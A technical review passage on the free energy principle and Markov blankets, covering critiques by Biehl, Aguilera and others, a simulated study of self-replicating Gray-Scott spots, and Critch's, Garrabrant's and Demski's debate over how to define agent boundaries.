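One step rewrites the motion of the internal and active states as if each climbed only its own slope of ln p. This leaves out part of the circulating motion, which Friston wrote as R. Assuming those terms are zero has an odd consequence. If the flow condition holds and no circulation links the inside to the blanket or the outside to anything else, the variables form a chain, η–s–a–μ, so information from an animal's eyes could reach its brain only through its muscles.

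Another step is the claim that there is always a belief q(η), set by the internal states alone, for which the system's motion reduces free energy. Biehl and colleagues give examples in which no such belief exists.

The remaining faulty step is the claim that q must equal the correct distribution. Friston reasoned that the gap between them has zero slope with respect to the internal states, and so must be at its minimum of zero. But a slope of zero everywhere shows only that the gap is constant. Biehl and colleagues show that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so the internal states need not encode accurate beliefs about anything.

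Later papers avoid these counterexamples by basing the belief on the *most likely* internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. This is a different theory, and its new problem is that the sensory and active states could equally well be said to hold the belief, because the most likely internal state is by definition a function of s and a. The actual internal states predict the outside no better than the blanket does.

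### How special the couplings have to be

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often a linear system that meets the flow condition also has a blanket. They studied weak links, where H can be expanded in powers of the link strengths. With C for the links between variables and σ² for the noise, and one variable of each kind, the leading terms are

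H_ημ ≈ −(1/4σ²) · (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

C_ηa is the influence of a on η, and the other coefficients follow the same pattern. Each product is non-zero when its blanket variable influences both the inside and the outside, as actions commonly do. For example, when the can-collecting robot drives its wheels, it changes its position in the room and drains its battery. The blanket then fails unless the two products cancel.

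A one-way loop, in which η influences s, s influences μ, μ influences a and a influences η, has no such shared influence, so the terms above vanish. Aguilera and colleagues report that stronger links generally bring the dependence back. A loop of equal links is an exception. If each link has strength 0.5 and the noise is equal, H_ημ is exactly zero. Cutting the link from a to η then breaks the blanket, even though it removes a route between inside and outside, because it leaves a covariance of about −0.003 between η and μ given s and a.

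The free energy argument also requires the circulating motion between the four groups of states to vanish, a condition that is harder to meet. In weakly coupled systems, Aguilera and colleagues find that this leaves only the chain η–s–a–μ, with every link equally strong in both directions. Living things depend on unequal exchange with their surroundings, for instance to regulate the flow of matter and energy across a membrane. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that systems meeting these requirements occupy "a very narrow space of parameters". *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) similarly calls Markov blankets "highly unusual" in living systems.

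Blankets are rare partly because the definition requires an exact zero, and link strengths drawn at random from a continuous range almost never cancel perfectly. The one-way chain fails by that standard, even though b blocks nearly all the information. It is more damaging that action and perception, which the blanket was supposed to organise, cause the leak.

### Average motion is not what the system does

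A separate problem remains even when the blanket is exact. The free energy argument equates the system's *average* motion, given the state of its blanket, with the change over time in its most likely state. Aguilera and colleagues show that these differ even in linear systems, because averaging over every occasion when the blanket had a given value discards information about how the system got there.

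In one of their simulations, with link strengths of ±0.1, the path predicted from the average motion wanders off at random, while the real variable does not. They also give a two-variable system that spirals in towards a resting point, although the average motion, calculated with the blanket variable held fixed, points away from that resting point.

Friston and his colleagues now say that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. The spiral is a problem for this weaker claim too, since the average is in the wrong direction. This matters particularly for stability objectives, because a system can reliably return to its resting point while the quantity meant to explain its stability suggests that it is moving away.

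### Two small systems away from equilibrium

Defenders of the principle have objected that living things are neither linear nor at equilibrium, a state in which a film of the system would look equally plausible played forwards or backwards. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) therefore measured conditional mutual information in two six-variable systems with no direct links between inside and outside.

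The first system couples two copies of the chaotic Lorenz equations, which also drive the particles in Friston's soup. One variable from each copy belongs to the blanket, and the other two form the inside or the outside. In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Friston and co-workers found a blanket after approximating this system's steady state with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues instead ran 10 million trajectories and estimated the actual distribution from a histogram with 25 bins per variable. With a coupling of 0.5, inside and outside still shared information when the blanket was known. With a coupling of zero, the same method estimated almost no shared information, so sampling error probably does not explain the result. The Gaussian approximation therefore has a blanket that the chaotic system lacks. Aguilera and colleagues note that Friston and co-workers had claimed a blanket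 only for the approximation.

The second is an Ising model, a network of units that are each +1 or −1 and tend to align with or oppose one another. It has six units, few enough to compute the probabilities exactly. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of random links and measured entropy production, which indicates how far a system is from equilibrium. When the links were all equal, the system was at equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was zero. When the links varied (with a spread parameter of 0.3), inside and outside shared information despite the blanket, and they tended to share more the further the system was from equilibrium. The effect was especially clear near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

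This is awkward for a theory of life, because living things are far from equilibrium. But six variables are very few, and the paper does not settle whether larger systems behave differently.

### Restating the principle

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that some of the points Biehl and colleagues raise "are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that the flow and density conditions are independent, and that Pearl's rule about parents, children and co-parents does not apply directly to flows. They now restrict the principle to systems that meet both conditions, and conclude that circulation in the motion of such systems may link external with sensory states, and internal with active states, but may not link one pair with the other.

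This is less restrictive than removing all circulation between groups, and it allows actions to influence the world directly. It is still demanding, because with one variable of each kind and equal noise, the restated form implies that s and a influence each other equally strongly. For example, if an eye affects a muscle, the muscle would have to affect the eye to the same degree.

The restatement repairs the logic by making the density condition a premise, so someone has to show that real systems satisfy it.

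### Does size help?

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, take up this task. They agree that missing links do not guarantee a blanket, and derive the exact extra requirement. In a linear system where μ has no direct influence on η, H_ημ is zero exactly when

Σ R_ηi · H_iμ = 0

The sum runs over every variable i except η. R_ηi is the circulation that links η to i, and H_iμ is the statistical dependence between i and μ given all the other variables. In the one-way chain, the sum has two terms, −0.220 for b and +0.183 for μ itself. They nearly cancel, leaving −0.037.

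Heins and Da Costa argue that large systems may be more likely to have blankets. If interactions are local, most entries of R and H are zero, so most of the products are zero too. They point out that whether blankets are "rare" depends on which systems one expects to meet, and that locality is an assumption about real systems. It is a large assumption here, because if H is mostly zeros, most pairs of variables are already conditionally independent given the rest, which is close to the argument's conclusion.

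Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, goes further, and drops the demand for an exact zero. He calls the sum above a *blanket index*, and says that a system has a *weak* blanket if the index is small compared with the largest value it could have. He treats the terms as independent random numbers with an average of zero and a fixed maximum size. For one internal and one external variable in a system of n variables, the probability that the index exceeds a fraction ε of its maximum is then less than

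2 · exp(−½ (n − 1) ε²)

With ε at 0.1, this gives about 1.4% for 1,000 variables. For six variables it gives 195%, which is uninformative, so the theorem is compatible with the failures that Aguilera and colleagues found.

Sakthivadivel's theorem limits the index only *relative to its maximum*, which grows with the number of variables. The dependence between η and μ is set by the sum itself. If its terms are independent, random and keep the same typical size, the sum grows roughly as the square root of n, even as it shrinks relative to the maximum. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved only relative "blanketed-ness". To show that the leak itself becomes small, one would also have to show that individual couplings weaken fast enough as systems grow. The theorem therefore supports less than two papers claim. *One person's modus ponens* cites it as a mathematical proof that essentially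 all systems have Markov blankets "in the appropriate sense" as they become large. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems.

Small leaks can also add up. Suppose that 1,000 internal variables each share 0.0008 nats with η when the blanket is known, as in the one-way chain, and that their errors are independent. Together they carry nearly half a nat of information about η that the blanket does not reveal, but an observer who checked them one at a time would conclude that the blanket was almost perfect.

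### Blankets made of histories

The other solution is to replace present values with histories. This rescues the one-way chain and also answers an objection about memory. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, observe that if present sensory and active states form an exact blanket, the inside can share no more information with the outside than those states do. A person sitting in the dark who remembers where the door is breaks this rule, because the memory is about the outside world but may have no trace in what the person is currently sensing or doing. Requiring present states to form an exact blanket would therefore rule out such memory, which is clearly too strict for a definition of an agent's boundary.

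Their alternative starts with a system already divided into two parts. They group together histories of one part that lead to the same predictions about what the other part will do next. The resulting summary keeps everything in one part's past that makes a difference to the other's future. Doing this in both directions gives a sensory summary and an active summary, which together form the *causal blanket*. The method needs neither a steady state nor linear dynamics. If the two parts' next steps are independent given everything that has happened so far, the causal blanket screens off one part's entire trajectory from the other's. If they are not, the remaining dependence measures how badly the description fits.

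Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two parts has a causal blanket. So a blanket exists whether one of the parts is a robot, half of the robot, or the robot and its charging station. The size of the leftover dependence might be a reason to prefer some divisions over others, but a researcher has to propose the divisions first.

Newer versions of the free energy principle are also stated over paths, and *One person's modus ponens* accepts much of the criticism of the steady-state version. Using paths makes the boundary more believable but loses the link to stability that the steady state provided in the 2013 version.

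Practical methods also have to find the blanket in data, which is difficult because the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Blankets that can move make the search harder still. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) makes the search manageable by fitting a simplified model that labels each component as internal, external or blanket and lets the labels change over time. The algorithm can follow a travelling wave. But it assumes that the simplified dynamics have blanket structure and looks for the best fit, so finding a blanket this way is not evidence that the original system has one. Testing whether it does requires separately measuring how much information the internal and external components share once the blanket is known.

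## Self-replicating chemical spots: measuring whether a boundary screens

John Pearson made this kind of measurement in October 2026 on a simulated chemical reaction whose spots grow, compete, divide and die. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, he drew a boundary around each spot and estimated how much information the inside and outside still share once the boundary's state is known. The exchange of chemicals across a spot's edge does not screen the inside from the outside. A thick band of the surroundings does, but such a band also screens patches that contain no spot.

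### Spots that grow, divide and die

The Gray-Scott reaction involves two chemicals, a food U and an activator V. When two molecules of V meet one of U, they convert it into a third V. V also decays into an inert product, fresh food seeps in everywhere, and both chemicals diffuse across a surface. If u and v are their concentrations, then

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + f(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (f + k)v

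The ∇² terms stand for diffusion, uv² is the rate of the reaction, f is the feed rate, and f + k is the rate at which V disappears. Food diffuses twice as fast as the activator.

The spots are patches with a lot of activator and little food. *Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (Pearson, 1993) first described them. At the settings that produce them, the only uniform state that can last is food with no activator, so a spot survives only while concentrations differ between it and its surroundings. Once a spot grows too large, this difference can no longer sustain its centre, which dies out and leaves two spots. Overcrowded spots die out together and leave a hole, and the surviving spots at its edge multiply until they fill it. *Experimental observation of self-replicating spots in a reaction-diffusion system* (Lee, McCormick and colleagues, 1994) reported such spots in a real reaction.

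*Motility at the origin of life* (2013) argues that the spots are like organisms in that their own activity keeps them in one place and they die if something disrupts them badly enough. Spots moved towards chemicals that the researchers added nearby with a simulated pipette, and divided when overfed. When the pipette removed chemicals, spots retreated, and they died if it came too close too fast.

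This makes the spots fair candidates for having blankets. In one way they are better candidates than the clump in Friston's soup, because a spot constantly replaces its contents, while the clump kept the same particles throughout. Influence travels from place to place only by diffusion, the kind of short-range coupling that Friston expected to produce blankets. But a spot has no membrane, and *Motility at the origin of life* notes that there is no exact point where it stops and the environment starts, so someone has to choose where to draw the boundary.

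### Drawing the line

Pearson simulated the reaction on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where a spot has a radius of about 20. His program marked every pixel with v above a threshold and located the peaks. It then inverted the image so that each peak became the bottom of a bowl, filled all the bowls with water at the same rate, and drew a border wherever water from two bowls met. Finally, it merged neighbouring regions that overlapped enough to count as a single spot.

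The inside, I, is the average of v in the spot's core, at least half a radius from its edge. The outside, E, is the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond the edge. For the blanket, Pearson used the net diffusive flux of each chemical, which is the amount that diffuses out across the edge minus the amount that diffuses in. This is a natural choice because, as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* points out, in statistical physics the fluxes into and out of a region fully characterise its effect on everything else.

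Reducing a spot and its surroundings to two averages discards nearly all the detail, but it cannot create a dependence between them, because each side is averaged separately. So if the averages remain dependent given the flux, the full inside and outside do too. This assumes that the placement of the edge does not depend on the concentrations being compared, which Pearson considers reasonable but did not verify.

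### A slow boundary with a directed exchange

Friston's account calls for a boundary that changes slowly compared with what it separates. A typical spot moves only 3% of its radius in the roughly 14 time units the background chemistry takes to recover from a disturbance. Its edge shifts by about the same amount between frames 10 time units apart, with the largest jumps at divisions and before deaths. But the fluxes, which are the proposed blanket, keep their values for about 60 time units, compared with 48 for the inside and 62 for the outside. They change more slowly than the inside but no more slowly than the outside, so Pearson leaves the strict version of this condition undecided.

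The account also requires some boundary states to carry influence inwards and others to carry it outwards. In all of roughly 96,000 observations of spots, food flowed in and activator flowed out. This is weak evidence, because spots were defined as places with a lot of activator, where food is scarce, and diffusion from high concentration to low would produce the same flows. Each flux also depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge, so neither is a one-way channel like an eye or a muscle.

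### Knowing the flux makes the dependence stronger

The third condition, conditional independence, is the one that makes a boundary a Markov blanket. Pearson first tested it with ordinary correlations. Spots with more activator inside tended to have less just outside, with a correlation of −0.24, which weakened to −0.19 after he adjusted for flux. Measured by squared correlations, the usual comparison, the adjustment removed 38% of the variance that inside and outside shared, which suggests that flux only partly screens one from the other. Three further sets of simulations, 2,500 runs in all, gave 38% to 40%.

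Conditional mutual information, which also picks up dependence that does not follow a straight line, gave a worse result:

| What the observer knows | Inside-outside dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux *raised* the dependence by 73%, and it rose in all 20 of Pearson's random samples of 8,000 observations. He also shuffled the outside values among spots with similar fluxes, which removes any dependence that flux does not account for. The real estimates were 21 to 32 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

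His explanation is that the flux of a chemical is a collider, a variable that both sides influence, because it depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside. Suppose the two concentrations were independent, each with variance 1, and the flux were their difference plus independent noise with variance 1. Given the flux, they would share 0.14 nats of information, because anyone who knows the flux and one concentration can better estimate the other.

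The example may also explain why the linear test looked better. Fixing the difference between two numbers creates a positive correlation, because they then rise and fall together, but the spots' correlation was negative to begin with. Part of the apparent screening could therefore be a positive dependence offsetting a negative one. Correlation also misses most of the dependence. For normally distributed variables, a correlation of −0.24 corresponds to only 0.03 nats of mutual information, less than half of the 0.075 that Pearson measured.

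To check the explanation, Pearson replaced flux, which is a difference across the boundary, with the concentrations at the edge, which are a state of the boundary itself. The dependence fell, as it should if the collider was the problem, but only by a fifth. He still kept flux as his main blanket variable, because choosing the variable that screens best would invite the objection that one can fit a blanket to anything after the fact.

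The boundary still failed to screen in most of Pearson's other checks, including when he allowed for crowding and when he compared each spot only with itself at other times. The failure was weakest in the youngest spots. Separating spots with a fixed threshold instead of water-filling gave a similar rise in dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, except in pairs of touching spots that this method had to split. In those pairs, flux removed more than half of a small dependence. Adjusting for a spot's size and shape as well as flux also reversed the sign of the correlation, to +0.25. Pearson attributes this to the close link between size and flux, which makes the adjusted flux almost a readout of the inside. That is plausible, but it shows that the linear result depends heavily on what one adjusts for.

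### Thick boundaries screen, with or without a spot

A mathematical result gives reason to expect a thicker boundary to screen better. *Locally interacting diffusions as space-time Markov random fields* (Lacker, Ramanan and Wu, 2019) studies networks of noisy variables in which each responds only to its neighbours. It proves that, with suitable starting conditions, a boundary two layers thick screens the history of the inside from the history of the outside. One layer is generally not enough, for the same reason that histories failed to screen in the two-way linear system. With four variables in a row, each of the middle two responds directly to only one of the ends, and the ends are independent once the histories of the middle two are known.

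The theorem does not cover single moments. Lacker and colleagues give a chain of five variables, all starting at zero, in which every pair is dependent at a given later time even when the other three are known. The remaining dependence can be tiny, though. After two time units, the first and fourth variables have a covariance of −0.003 given the second and third.

Pearson tested boundary thickness directly. He took a band of the field around each spot and summarised it with three averages of each chemical. He then measured how much information the inside still gave about a 24-pixel ring beyond the band once those averages were known. He repeated this for disks of matching size placed where there was no spot.

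| Dependence (nats) with a band of | No width (flux alone) | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Around empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

(Negative values are estimation noise. The first figure for spots is higher than 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.)

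A band of 24 pixels, a little over one spot radius, screens a spot almost completely. Part of the improvement over narrower bands has other causes. The outer ring moves further away as the band widens, and even with only the flux known, the linear dependence is concentrated within about one radius of the edge. Adding variables also shrinks estimates of this kind, even when the variables are uninformative. In a related test, adding seven columns of random numbers cut the estimate from 0.134 to 0.046 nats. Neither effect is likely to explain a fall all the way to zero, but the table probably overstates how much the band screens.

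The comparison with empty disks matters more for the question of where an agent ends. The disks were easier to screen than the spots, needing a band of only 16 pixels, so screening does not mark out organisms. Diffusion makes any patch of the field nearly independent of distant patches once the region between them is known. Someone who searched this simulation for regions with good blankets would find them everywhere, and would still need another way to tell which ones contained a spot. Only the extra 8 pixels of dependence are specific to the spots, and Pearson's figures for the disks come from a single sample of 8,000.

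Sakthivadivel suggests that small leaks should not count against a blanket. This supports treating the thick band as an approximate blanket, but not the flux or the concentration at the edge, because their leaks are large. Friston's defenders can fairly reply that they always expected a boundary of finite thickness, but then the boundary includes a stretch of the environment as wide as the spot's radius.

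### What a different test might find

Pearson measured everything at single instants. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* defines blankets over whole paths and says that systems built with a blanket usually lack it in their steady state, which would make his result unsurprising. The paper argues that a known boundary path acts as an outside force on two otherwise separate systems. This argument fails when a boundary variable responds to both sides, as flux does, because knowing its path then links the two sides. Conditioning on the history of a two-layer boundary would be a fairer test of the newer theory.

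The simulation is also deterministic, whereas Friston's argument assumes random noise. Pearson uses the chaotic variation among spots as a substitute, which requires that snapshots of a long run sample a stable distribution. His runs agree closely with one another, but he cannot prove that they meet this requirement. He also tested only one setting of the feed and decay rates, and a few candidate boundaries. Some other set of variables might screen a spot from its surroundings, although the two averages he used for inside and outside would not explain why flux failed to do so.

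### A free energy that follows the life cycle

Pearson then calculated a variational free energy for the spots, even though the flux had failed as a blanket. He treated the outside as the hidden state and the flux as the observation, used the inside to set a belief about the outside, and fitted bell-shaped distributions to the data. The penalty for wrong beliefs was typically only 0.01 nats, so the free energy was almost exactly the surprise of a spot's flux, given the fluxes of the whole population.

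Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose as division approached, fell when the spot split, and began to rise again in the daughters, a pattern that resembles a creature's life cycle. But a much cruder measure that involves no beliefs, the squared difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, produced nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. For individual spots the correlation was 0.86, or 0.71 after a flexible adjustment for size.

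The chemistry explains the pattern, because the food that flows into a spot equals what the reaction consumes there minus what the feed supplies. A free energy built from flux therefore mostly tracks how fast the spot consumes food. Pearson denies that this shows inference, because the equations of the reaction contain nothing that computes a belief, and the free energy would be the same whether or not the spot was inferring anything. In his view, a fit counts as evidence only if it could have failed had the hypothesis been false. A flexible model will fit almost any smooth, roughly bell-shaped data.

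*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) makes a similar distinction about the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed. An observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but it is better to say that the governor *is* a model of its environment than that it *has* one. The claim that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made. The spots' free energy does not meet that standard, because the comparison with an average profile already predicts the rise and fall.

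The thick band would not be enough to support the interpretation either, because Friston's recent version also requires a smooth relation between the expected inside and the expected outside given the blanket, and Pearson did not test the band for this. The spots' free energy also peaks just before they divide, so they multiply by growing into an unusual condition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they keep their surprise low.

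## Agents that move: Critch's directed boundary and the objection to it

Pearson's program had to find each spot again in every frame, by its high concentration of activator, before he could measure what its edge screened. Most agents have no such marker. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, has proposed a definition of a boundary meant to fit a cell, a person or a country, partly because he hopes to get AI systems to respect such boundaries. He measures how much influence gets past the boundary from one moment to the next, rather than whether it screens the inside from the outside at a single moment.

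### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. He divides the complete state into the viscera V (the interior), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The viscera mainly control A, which carries the system's actions, and the environment mainly controls P, which carries the system's perceptions. Every detail of the world must appear exactly once across the four parts, but the parts don't have to be regions of space. Friston's μ, a, s and η divide a system in nearly the same way.

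Two quantities measure the leaks:

Infil = Aggₜ CMI( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil = Aggₜ CMI( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Agg combines all the time steps into one number, for example by averaging. *Infiltration* is how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the system's next viscera and actions, when the prediction already uses V, A and P. *Exfiltration* is how much knowing the viscera improves a prediction of the next perceptions and environment, when the prediction already uses A, P and E.

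These formulas in effect quantify the flow condition from the dispute over linear systems. A delayed response, which broke the blanket in the one-way chain, does not break the boundary here. But if a time step is long enough for light to hit the eye and affect the brain, ordinary perception will count as infiltration.

The size of a leak can be calculated in a simple example with coins. At each step, E is a fresh toss of a fair coin, P takes the value that E had one step earlier, V takes the value that P had, and A takes the value that V had. Infiltration is zero, because everything that reaches V comes through P. Now suppose that one time in ten V bypasses P and copies E directly, like a drug that reaches the brain without passing through the senses. When P is heads, the next V is certain to be heads if E is also heads, but has only a 90% chance of being heads if E is tails. The uncertainty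 about the next V is 0.199 nats for someone who knows only P, and averages 0.163 nats for someone who also knows E. Infiltration is the difference, 0.036 nats.

Information leaks in the other direction if V again copies P faithfully but the next E copies V one time in ten. Exfiltration is then 0.005 nats. If the next E copies A instead, exfiltration is zero, because that influence leaves through the active boundary.

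### A rule that keeps itself true

Critch then adds a *decision rule*, which takes V, A and P as inputs and gives probabilities for the next V and A. E is not an input, so the rule describes the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. One error measure he suggests is the average extra surprise from predicting the system with the rule instead of the true probabilities. On that measure, the best possible rule's error equals the infiltration. In the leaky coin world, the best rule predicts that V will copy P 95% of the time, and its error is the same 0.036 nats.

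Critch defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary and viscera carry out a decision process that keeps this description true. The definition is deliberately circular. If a bacterium swims into bleach, the rule that described it soon stops predicting anything about its remains, so the choice to swim there ended the system in Critch's sense. The environment has its own rule, which predicts P and E from A, P and E. When that rule also stays accurate, the system has something like a niche.

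The decision rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open up to exchange DNA, influence passes directly into both, but there is no violation if each one's own rule led it to open. Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a shared norm among living systems, because they can define it without referring to anyone's particular tastes. He thinks this can be stated and proved as a theorem, but he has not done so.

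The definition seems too broad because Critch leaves open which rules count. A stone appears to qualify with the rule "stay as you are", which can remain accurate for centuries. Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agent-like, but that choice of word doesn't exclude things that aren't alive.

### Three reasons not to start from free energy

Critch considers it a crucial mistake to treat living systems as minimisers of free energy, partly because many organisms *satisfice*, or settle for good enough. This is evidence against describing life as optimisation, but less clearly against stability objectives. If an agent's preferred distribution over temperatures is flat across a comfortable range, every temperature in that range is equally unsurprising, and the agent has no reason to look for a better one.

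Critch also argues that the assumption of minimisation overlooks organisms' ability to bargain with each other, save energy and spend it on other goals. As worded, this argument seems to mix two meanings of "energy". Organisms save physical energy by not fighting, whereas variational free energy is a quantity of information. He is still right that the spare resources can go to more or less arbitrary projects. A free energy account could accommodate these by writing each project into the preferences, but then the preferences alone would explain the behaviour.

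His remaining reason is the most persuasive. He thinks organisms persist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. A heavily sedated patient in a quiet ward meets few surprises but has stopped deciding anything. A defender could answer that the patient's model expects an active life, which makes the ward surprising. But that answer relies on decision-making again, as part of what the model expects. Critch's alternative is also a kind of stability objective, though it keeps a pattern of deciding stable rather than a temperature or a blood sugar level. In an AI system, a tendency to preserve that pattern could be dangerous. He supports none of the three reasons with an experiment.

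### Features that belong to both sides

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agency, welcomed most of the definition but doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts. Skin temperature, for instance, depends on both blood flow and the weather. A feature like this counts as a leak whether the modeller labels it active or passive. Suppose a boundary feature copies the viscera, V, half the time and the environment, E, the other half, where V and E are independent fair coins. The environment's influence counts as 0.22 nats of infiltration if the feature is labelled active, and the viscera's influence counts as 0.22 nats of exfiltration if it is labelled passive. The chemical flux at the edge of Pearson's spots has the same problem.

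Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This method always gives an answer, but it does not reduce the leak, and Garrabrant was not convinced that the resulting categories would be natural. Garrabrant would let the active and passive parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive part would be the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. He would also count the boundary as part of both the agent and its environment, and define all of these as features of the world instead of as physical nodes in a graph.

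### The frog that may hop either way

Garrabrant's last suggestion matters for an objection by Sam Eisenstat, which Abram Demski presented in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). The objection uses a model close to physics, with one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket in Pearl's graphs is a set of these variables. In the example, a frog sits in the middle one of three regions and hops away from any shadow that falls beside it.

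| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hop | air | frog | air |
| After a shadow on the right | frog | air | air |
| After a shadow on the left | air | air | frog |

The modeller has to choose one set of variables for both outcomes. A set that contains both the left and right regions after the hop always includes some air. A set that contains neither leaves out the frog, and a set that contains only one is wrong half the time. Waiting to see where the frog lands doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before the values are known. Once all the values are known, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set would count as a blanket.

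If the frog always hopped left, the set could follow it by containing the middle region before the hop and the left region after it. The difficulty arises only when the frog's path depends on what it meets, as it does for nearly everything people call an agent. A modeller could add a variable for "the frog's state, wherever it is", but defining that variable would require identifying the frog first, which is what the blanket is for.

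Martin Biehl had reached a similar conclusion in his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017). His example is the glider, a small shape that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulated world of black and white cells. A set of variables that follows a glider along one path will not fit a history in which the glider goes elsewhere. Biehl therefore identifies entities with patterns, which are *values* of particular variables, instead of with the variables themselves.

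In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017), such an entity acts when a different entity could have occupied the same cells in identical surroundings and had a different next step. The two next steps may differ in the values of the same cells or, as with the frog's hop, in which cells the entity occupies. The second kind of difference is an *extent action*. The approach therefore handles movement, but Biehl and Polani say that nobody has yet worked out probabilistic or information measures for extent actions. The approach also requires a separate criterion for which patterns count as entities, and the thesis leaves goals undefined.

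### Wentworth's reply and its price

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that the objection relies on too narrow a definition of a blanket. Any random variable can be a blanket if it makes two parts of the world independent, even if it isn't a set of nodes in the graph. The light falling on the frog's skin is such a variable, even though the skin may be in either of two places.

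Suppose the left and right regions are each equally likely to be lit or dark, the frog is equally likely to land in either region, and its internal state copies the light where it lands. The mutual information between the frog's state and the light on the right is 0.22 nats given only the light on the left, and zero given the light on the frog's skin. Demski accepted the point and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

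The retraction is only partial, because the two still disagreed about what was left of the argument. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the blanket idea is missing something about where the agent is. Demski replied that someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both points seem right. The frog example shows that a blanket can follow a moving agent, but its variable is defined using the phrase "the frog's skin", so whoever defined it could already recognise a frog.

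It also gives up some causal structure. In Pearl's graphs, a blanket made of nodes has arrows going in and out, which lets Critch speak of perceptions and actions. The light on the frog's skin has no single place in the graph. An experimenter could change it by switching the left lamp, switching the right lamp or moving the frog, and each would have different further effects. One possible repair is to add a second, coarser causal model that contains the frog as a variable. This would also require a map from the detailed model to the coarser one that matches interventions in one to interventions in the other, and finding that map would be the hard part.

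Critch's definition allows its four parts to be any functions of the world's state that together preserve all the information in it. The parts don't have to be sets of nodes, so the objection doesn't refute the definition. But many functions qualify, and a researcher needs some way of finding the right ones.

### Recovering boundaries from data

One attempt is the causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues, which are built from histories instead of present values. Their paper contains theorems but no experiments. It works through an example with a discrete-time version of Friston's equations, where direct influence runs only through s and a. The method recovers exactly s and a, provided that each variable actually affects what the equations allow it to affect.

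The paper also breaks down how strongly two parts, X and Y, are integrated:

total integration = flow from X to Y + flow from Y to X + leftover

The causal blanket captures both flows, but not the dependence between the two parts' next steps that remains once their past is known. That dependence may come from measuring too slowly, or from joint behaviour that does not reduce to one part influencing the other. The method also cannot find the frog, because it needs the two parts in advance, and someone has to supply the frog's history, wherever it hopped, as one of them.

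*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, drops that requirement. Their algorithm labels each component as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but a component cannot go from object to environment without first becoming boundary. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the fit with the highest score, using a measure that favours simple descriptions.

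- In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide, the most common solution made the moving balls the object, whichever side they were on. The boundary consisted of balls in the brief moment of collision, so most of the time it had no members. In another common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary between a moving ball on one side and a moving ball on the other.
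- On a burning fuse, the object was the flame and the boundary was the front and back of the reaction zone. When the flame went out, the object disappeared.
- In the Lorenz system, which has a single point moving chaotically between two loops, the point was "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between.
- In Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, the algorithm found five objects: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

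The fuse is the most impressive result, since Friston had denied in 2013 that a flame could have a blanket. It shows that a moving boundary is no obstacle in practice. But even there, the internal variable mostly tracked the heat released, while the environment's variable tracked where the flame was. Some runs instead identified the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

The other results make it hard to argue that the labels pick out agents. The Lorenz example has a single moving point, but the algorithm split its path into an object and an environment because the model required both. The algorithm divided the cell into a series of parts and stages, and relabelled its membrane when it grew arms. A biologist might find those labels useful, but they don't identify the cell as a single individual that persists through change.

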